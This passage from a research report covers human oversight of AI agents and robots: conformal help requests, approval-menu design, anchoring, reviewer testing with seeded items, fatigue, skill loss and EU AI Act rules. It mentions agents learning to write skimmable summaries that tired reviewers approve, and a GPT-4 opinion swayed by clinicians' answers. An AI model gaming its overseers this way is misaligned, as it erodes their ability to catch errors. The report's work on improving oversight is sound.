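| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.06 | No | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | No | No |

The robot asks in both cases, but it offers more options under the stricter target. The method works because a new instruction of the same kind as the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking by s, and the right option passes the threshold in 17 of them.

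This holds even if the model's scores are poor, though poor scores lead to more questions. The 85% rate is an average over possible calibration sets. The true rate for a single set would typically differ from it by about eight percentage points with 19 cases, and by about two with 400. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label, and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold with 99% probability.

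The researchers tested KnowNo on a real robot in an office kitchen, with deliberately ambiguous instructions and a target of 85%. They compared it with a robot that never asked for help and with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of score until their combined score reaches a set level.

| Method | Tasks where the robot asked | Right plan chosen | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 67% | 87% | 76% |
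| Simpler rule | 81% | 87% | 75% |
| Never asks | 0% | 62% | 51% |

KnowNo met its target rate of correct plans with fewer questions than the simpler rule. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, it still chose the right plan 87% of the time when tested without the robot, but it asked a question in 86% of tasks.

Longer tasks need a stricter threshold, because the right option has to pass it at every step. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest score the model gave to a right action at any step. With a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting food this way chose the right plan in 76% of trials, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Requests this frequent are a heavy load for anyone supervising several robots.

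Better training can reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to plan moves in a simulated grid, with a penalty for wrong options that pass the threshold alongside the right one. With a target of 95%, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary training made the model better at the task and reduced this to 12.7% of steps. Adding the penalty reduced it further to 9.7%, with no loss of correct plans.

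### What the guarantee leaves out

The right option may be missing from the list. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", partly deals with this, because a user who sees it can supply the missing action. But if that option scores below the threshold and only one listed option remains, the robot acts without asking. The guarantee covers such failures only to the extent that they also occur among the calibration cases. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to question answering, warns that filtering out awkward calibration examples changes the mix of cases the guarantee depends on.

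New cases may also differ from the old ones. The sets in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) were designed to contain the right label for 95% of images, but they did so for only about 80% of images degraded by blur, snow or frost. The sets grew as the classifier became less certain, but for hard images the typical set went from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, too many for a useful menu. Wang and colleagues' robot planner met its target in 80 unfamiliar scenarios, but the method doesn't guarantee this when conditions change.

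Even on familiar cases, the 85% target is an average over all instructions. If one instruction in ten involves a hazard, a robot could get all of those wrong and still reach the target by succeeding on 94.4% of the others.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out the right plan, which is why KnowNo completed only 76% of its kitchen tasks. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success and User Experience* (2026) adds that a robot can't ask for help with a failure it doesn't recognise.

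Finally, Ren and colleagues assume that the user always picks correctly. If users picked wrongly in 10% of the kitchen questions where the right option was available, the share of right plans would fall from 87% to about 81%. If a tired user always clicked the highest-scoring option, the robot would behave as if it never asked, and only 62% of its plans would be right.

Prepared answers also help more when an instruction is ambiguous than when a task is difficult. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work that separates these two kinds of uncertainty. A person who asks an agent for a bowl knows which bowl they meant, but they may know no better than the agent which of three repairs will fix a program.

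### Do menus improve people's choices?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that were equally likely to contain the right answer. A conformal set also shows how confident the model is, because it is short when confidence is high and long when confidence is low.

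In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Unless the images were very easy, people did better with smaller sets of labels to choose from, provided the set included the right one. Participants who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could also select "Other" and give a different label.

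This is evidence against offering "none of these", but it may not apply to agents. The classifier was right about 85% of the time and people working alone 76%, so people had more to lose than to gain by rejecting its menu. Mistaken rejections also have different consequences in labelling and in overseeing agents. Suppose the right option is missing from 50 of 1,000 menus, and "none of these" helps the reviewer catch 25 of those. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly rejects 4% of the other 950 menus, or 38. In labelling, accuracy falls if every mistaken rejection leads to a wrong label. When an agent is waiting, the 38 mistakes cause only delays, while the 25 catches prevent wrong actions. The extra choice is worthwhile if a wrong action is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a delay.

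### Defaults and first suggestions

A menu of prepared answers can influence which one a reviewer chooses. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants found that preselecting an option shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. With two options, people chose the preselected one about 27 percent more. The effect varied widely and was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Reviewers could easily take a preselected "allow" on an approval prompt in both ways.

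*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects from defaults. It describes a study of organ donation in which 82% of people chose to donate when that was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose for themselves. With nothing preselected, people chose to donate almost as often as when donating was the default, and far more often than when not donating was. The people studied were consumers and citizens, not people reviewing AI, so the size of the effect on approval prompts is unknown.

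A machine's suggestion can anchor reviewers even if no answer is preselected. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight had to record their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. The gap was 11 percentage points for findings that were not critical to the animal's health and 2 points for critical ones.

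Seeing the AI's results first helped reviewers when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least, accuracy rose from 94% to 96% in the first case and fell from 66% to 62% in the second. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% when reviewers saw the AI's results first and 90% when they didn't.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

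Making people commit to an answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make them think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. One group answered first and could then revise, another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

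| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced errors caused by bad suggestions but did not eliminate them, and people without any AI did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that people with the forcing designs identified the ingredient less often when the AI was right, about 67% of the time instead of 72%.

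Participants found the forcing designs more complex and rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system often, though the last two differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design protects against bad suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a simple delay.

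Answering first may also anchor reviewers to their own answer instead of the AI's. The radiologists who answered first later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They took no longer than the other group, averaging about 190 seconds per image, but rated the AI as less useful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this order for accountants but calls it an open question whether it reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first view.

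Clinicians were more willing than the radiologists to revise their answers in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). In the trial, 70 clinicians worked through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, which rose to 82% after they saw the AI's opinion. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. The system gave clinicians who had answered first a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, which may explain why they revised more. However, the AI's supposedly independent opinion showed signs of being influenced by their answers.

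When a person and an AI answer separately, neither answer influences the other. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which the person and the AI first decide independently. The independent procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, which covered more than 41,000 human decisions in areas such as medical diagnosis and misinformation.

For approval prompts, answering first makes the reviewer work out a response unaided, which is the effort the menu was meant to save. Answering first makes most sense for the few actions where the reviewer's main job is to catch a serious mistake by the machine. The case for it is weaker where the machine is usually better than the reviewer, as in both medical studies.

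### Rules for designing a menu

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Drop options that are very unlikely to be right | Supported by tests on human choices, including Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's image task |
| Preselect nothing | Supported by research on other decisions, but untested for approving agents' actions |
| Include "none of these" | Lowered accuracy in image labelling; untested for agents, where a needless rejection may cost less |
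| Ask for the reviewer's own answer first if a miss would be serious | Mixed results in medicine; untested for agents |
| Shuffle the options so that the model's favourite isn't always first | Untested |
| Show the consequence beside each option | Untested for menus, though it helped on single approval prompts |

Shuffling the answers would stop reviewers from always accepting the model's top-ranked answer just by clicking the first one. It might also slow down careful reviewers, who could no longer use the order as a clue to which answers the model ranked as more likely.

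Showing the consequence of each option could take reviewers more time than the menu saves. In the approval-screen experiment, people took about 33 seconds to judge one action with its consequence shown. If each of four options took that long, one menu would take more than two minutes. A short description of how the options differ, such as which files each would delete, might be enough, but researchers would need to test whether reviewers still notice a dangerous option.

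## Testing reviewers and organising their work

An organisation can't judge its reviewers by the errors they report, because it doesn't know how many they missed. It can estimate this with seeded test items, which are cases with known answers placed in the queue, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The share of bad test items that a reviewer catches directly estimates their hit rate. The queue should also contain good test items, to measure false alarms.

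### How many test items are enough

Anthropic planted one command per tester, which was enough to measure the group but not any one person. Suppose a company wants to distinguish reviewers who catch 90% of bad cases from those who catch 70%. The table shows how often tests of different lengths would put a reviewer in the wrong group.

| Bad test items | Pass mark | 90% reviewers who fail | 70% reviewers who pass |
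|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 16 | 4% | 24% |
| 40 | 33 | 4% | 6% |

Raising the pass mark to nine on a ten-item test would let through only 15% of the weaker reviewers but fail 26% of the better ones. Keeping both error rates near 5% takes about 40 items. If bad test items make up 2% of the queue and each reviewer handles 100 cases a day, collecting 40 results per reviewer takes 20 working days.

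Finding out whether reviewers get worse during the day takes more items, because the company has to compare two uncertain rates. The usual approximation for the number needed in each period is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 90% in the first hour to 70% in the last, n is 59. A group of 20 reviewers could supply that many results in a day, with three test items each in both hours, but the results wouldn't show which of them had tired.

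Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test item could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak grounds for any of these, because a reviewer who catches 90% of bad test items and sees five a day will miss at least one on 41% of days. An unnecessary break does little harm, but a company should wait for more results before retraining anyone.

### Review times and override rates

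Review times and override rates are easier to collect than test results because software can record them for every case. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for reviewers who speed up while their approval rate stays the same, or who take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Another warning sign is a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

All of these patterns can have innocent explanations. Reviewers may speed up because they have learned the work or because the screen has improved. In the approval-screen experiment, people with the consequence screen decided slightly faster than people with the log and didn't approve more unsafe requests.

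Override rates are as ambiguous as the approval rates discussed earlier. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean the officers checked carefully and the system was usually right, or that they checked very little. A change in either rate is a good reason to add test items, but it doesn't show by itself that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

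### Test images in airport X-rays

Airports have long used seeded test items to measure baggage screeners' performance. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

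Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million test images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to put a threat in 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many images it takes to score one screener reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

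k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7, for example, raises it to 0.82. This formula fitted the airport's data well.

| Reliability | Images needed in the first half-year | Images needed in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. By the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to reach that standard. More images are needed than the 40 items in the earlier example because the test has to separate people whose true catch rates are closer than 90% and 70%. The number needed rose over time because most screeners came to catch nearly all the test images, which left little difference between them. Harder images would have separated them better.

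The scores predict how well screeners detect real objects. The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the X-ray, and screeners caught 79% of them. A screener whose score on test images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item, after allowing for differences such as the type of object and the difficulty of the test. But screeners caught a larger share of the test images than of the real objects, so their scores overstate how many real threats they find.

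Tests can overestimate reviewers when the test images are too easy. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 images from an airport's system, with and without the inserted threats. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag had a much larger effect. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when they left out simple, uncluttered bags, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered one. A company that tests its reviewers with obviously destructive commands will overestimate them in the same way.

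It is less certain that the test images improve detection. They should help, because they make threats less rare and give screeners immediate feedback, both of which helped people in the laboratory. Catch rates at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but the study had no comparison group working without test images, and the researchers couldn't separate better detection from familiarity with the images. Screeners saw an average of about 345 test images every half-year, so someone who worked there all four years would have seen roughly 2,800. The images came from two libraries of about 1,000 each, and every threat appeared in four of those images, from different angles.

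The method can also do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see artificial threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image, so they recommend continuing covert tests. Reviewers of an AI agent could form a similar habit if every dangerous command they refused turned out to be a test.

### Breaks, rotation and a second reader

Screeners at the airport in Buser's study usually rotated between four checkpoint positions about every 20 minutes, so nobody watched the X-ray screen for long. The study did not test the effect of this rotation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running jobs among several people, but they did not measure the effects either. The evidence on breaks from earlier sections is mixed. A half-hour break fully restored detection in Mackworth's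 experiment, but the Swedish nurses' urgency ratings hardly differed before and after a break.

The mammogram study mentioned earlier, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, gives a rough idea of what breaks could achieve. If the fall was steady, the average rate was 72%. A break after 50 readings that completely restored the radiologists would raise the average to 75%, and a break after every 25 would raise it to 76.5%. These are worthwhile gains for a few breaks, but radiologists would still miss most of the cancers they missed without them.

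A second reader could achieve more. If two radiologists each detect 72% of cancers and miss different ones at random, together they will detect 92%. In practice the gain must be smaller, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. If half of the cancers that one reader misses are invisible to every reader, two readers will detect 84%. Two readers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients and either can call a patient back, the rate rises to almost 10%.

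The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, either to check the first reviewer's decision or to decide separately without seeing it. Checking a colleague's decision gives time for reflection, but the first answer may sway the second reviewer, as an AI's suggestion can. Separate decisions avoid this.

A second reading also uses attention that reviewers could spend on other cases. In Turan's capacity model, two reviewers who each start to tire after 25 cases miss about 13% of the dangerous ones if they split a queue of 100 evenly. If both review all 100 in the same order and either can refuse, they miss about 31%, because both are exhausted by the later cases. Turan assumed this rate of tiring, so the exact figures mean little, but a company short of reviewers should probably keep second readings for its most dangerous cases.

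### Losing the skill to oversee

Rest can restore reviewers' attention but not skills they have forgotten. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents erodes the skills that oversight requires, or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work have fewer chances to look for evidence, question a result or practise the task. Beginners may never learn enough to recognise a mistake, and experts start to rely on shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do.

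Training agents on tired users' approvals could make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve, which would give reviewers even less reason to look closely.

To preserve skills, they propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, learn what kinds of errors to expect, and learn to notice when their own attention is failing. They also propose that reviewers know the field and not benefit from the approval, and that employers drop targets that reward volume. The EDPS gives Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example of the harm such targets can do. Staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed them without proper review, partly because managers valued the number of notices over their accuracy.

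One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. They also cite users' own accounts of losing attention, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is thin, because essay writing is not oversight and neither kind of evidence shows that the effects last. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many silent defects programmers fixed, although 36 people are too few to rule out a gradual loss of skill.

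Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong or anchor people's judgement, and that no interface can fully make up for long sessions or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. The consequence screen results support both sides, since the screen reduced unsafe approvals but did not come close to eliminating them.

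The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are reliably aligned with what people want. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while safety rules require oversight now. Training on people's preferences cannot replace oversight either, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less critical. Developers would need to check approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality, which seeded test items could provide. Repeating such tests on the same people over a year, with and without regular unaided practice, would also test the skill-loss argument better than the existing evidence does.

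Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff instead of to support them. Reviewers may also change their behaviour just to improve their results. One who knows that fast approvals look suspicious can wait 20 seconds before clicking "yes" without reading any more than before. Reporting results for groups would reduce the pressure on individuals, and a company would have enough data to measure a group's catch rate long before it could measure one person's.

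### What European rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the risk of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since general warnings to be careful had little effect in earlier experiments. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

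Article 14's one rule about staffing covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards could eventually add detail, but as of October 2026 European Parliament Research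 listed only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The EDPS's 2025 guidance is more practical, though it does not claim to interpret the law. It recommends giving reviewers enough time, and notes that judging whether a photograph shows a driving offence takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving. It also recommends training that exposes reviewers to real system failures, outside audits of how much reviewers depend on the system, and occasional simulated anomalies, modelled on threat image projection.

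Neither Article 14 nor the guidance sets a maximum number of cases per hour, a limit on session length or a minimum catch rate. A regulator could argue that someone with ten seconds per case can't oversee a system effectively, but would have no official figure to cite. The European Union has a more specific rule for baggage screeners, who must take extra training if their score on test images falls below a set threshold.
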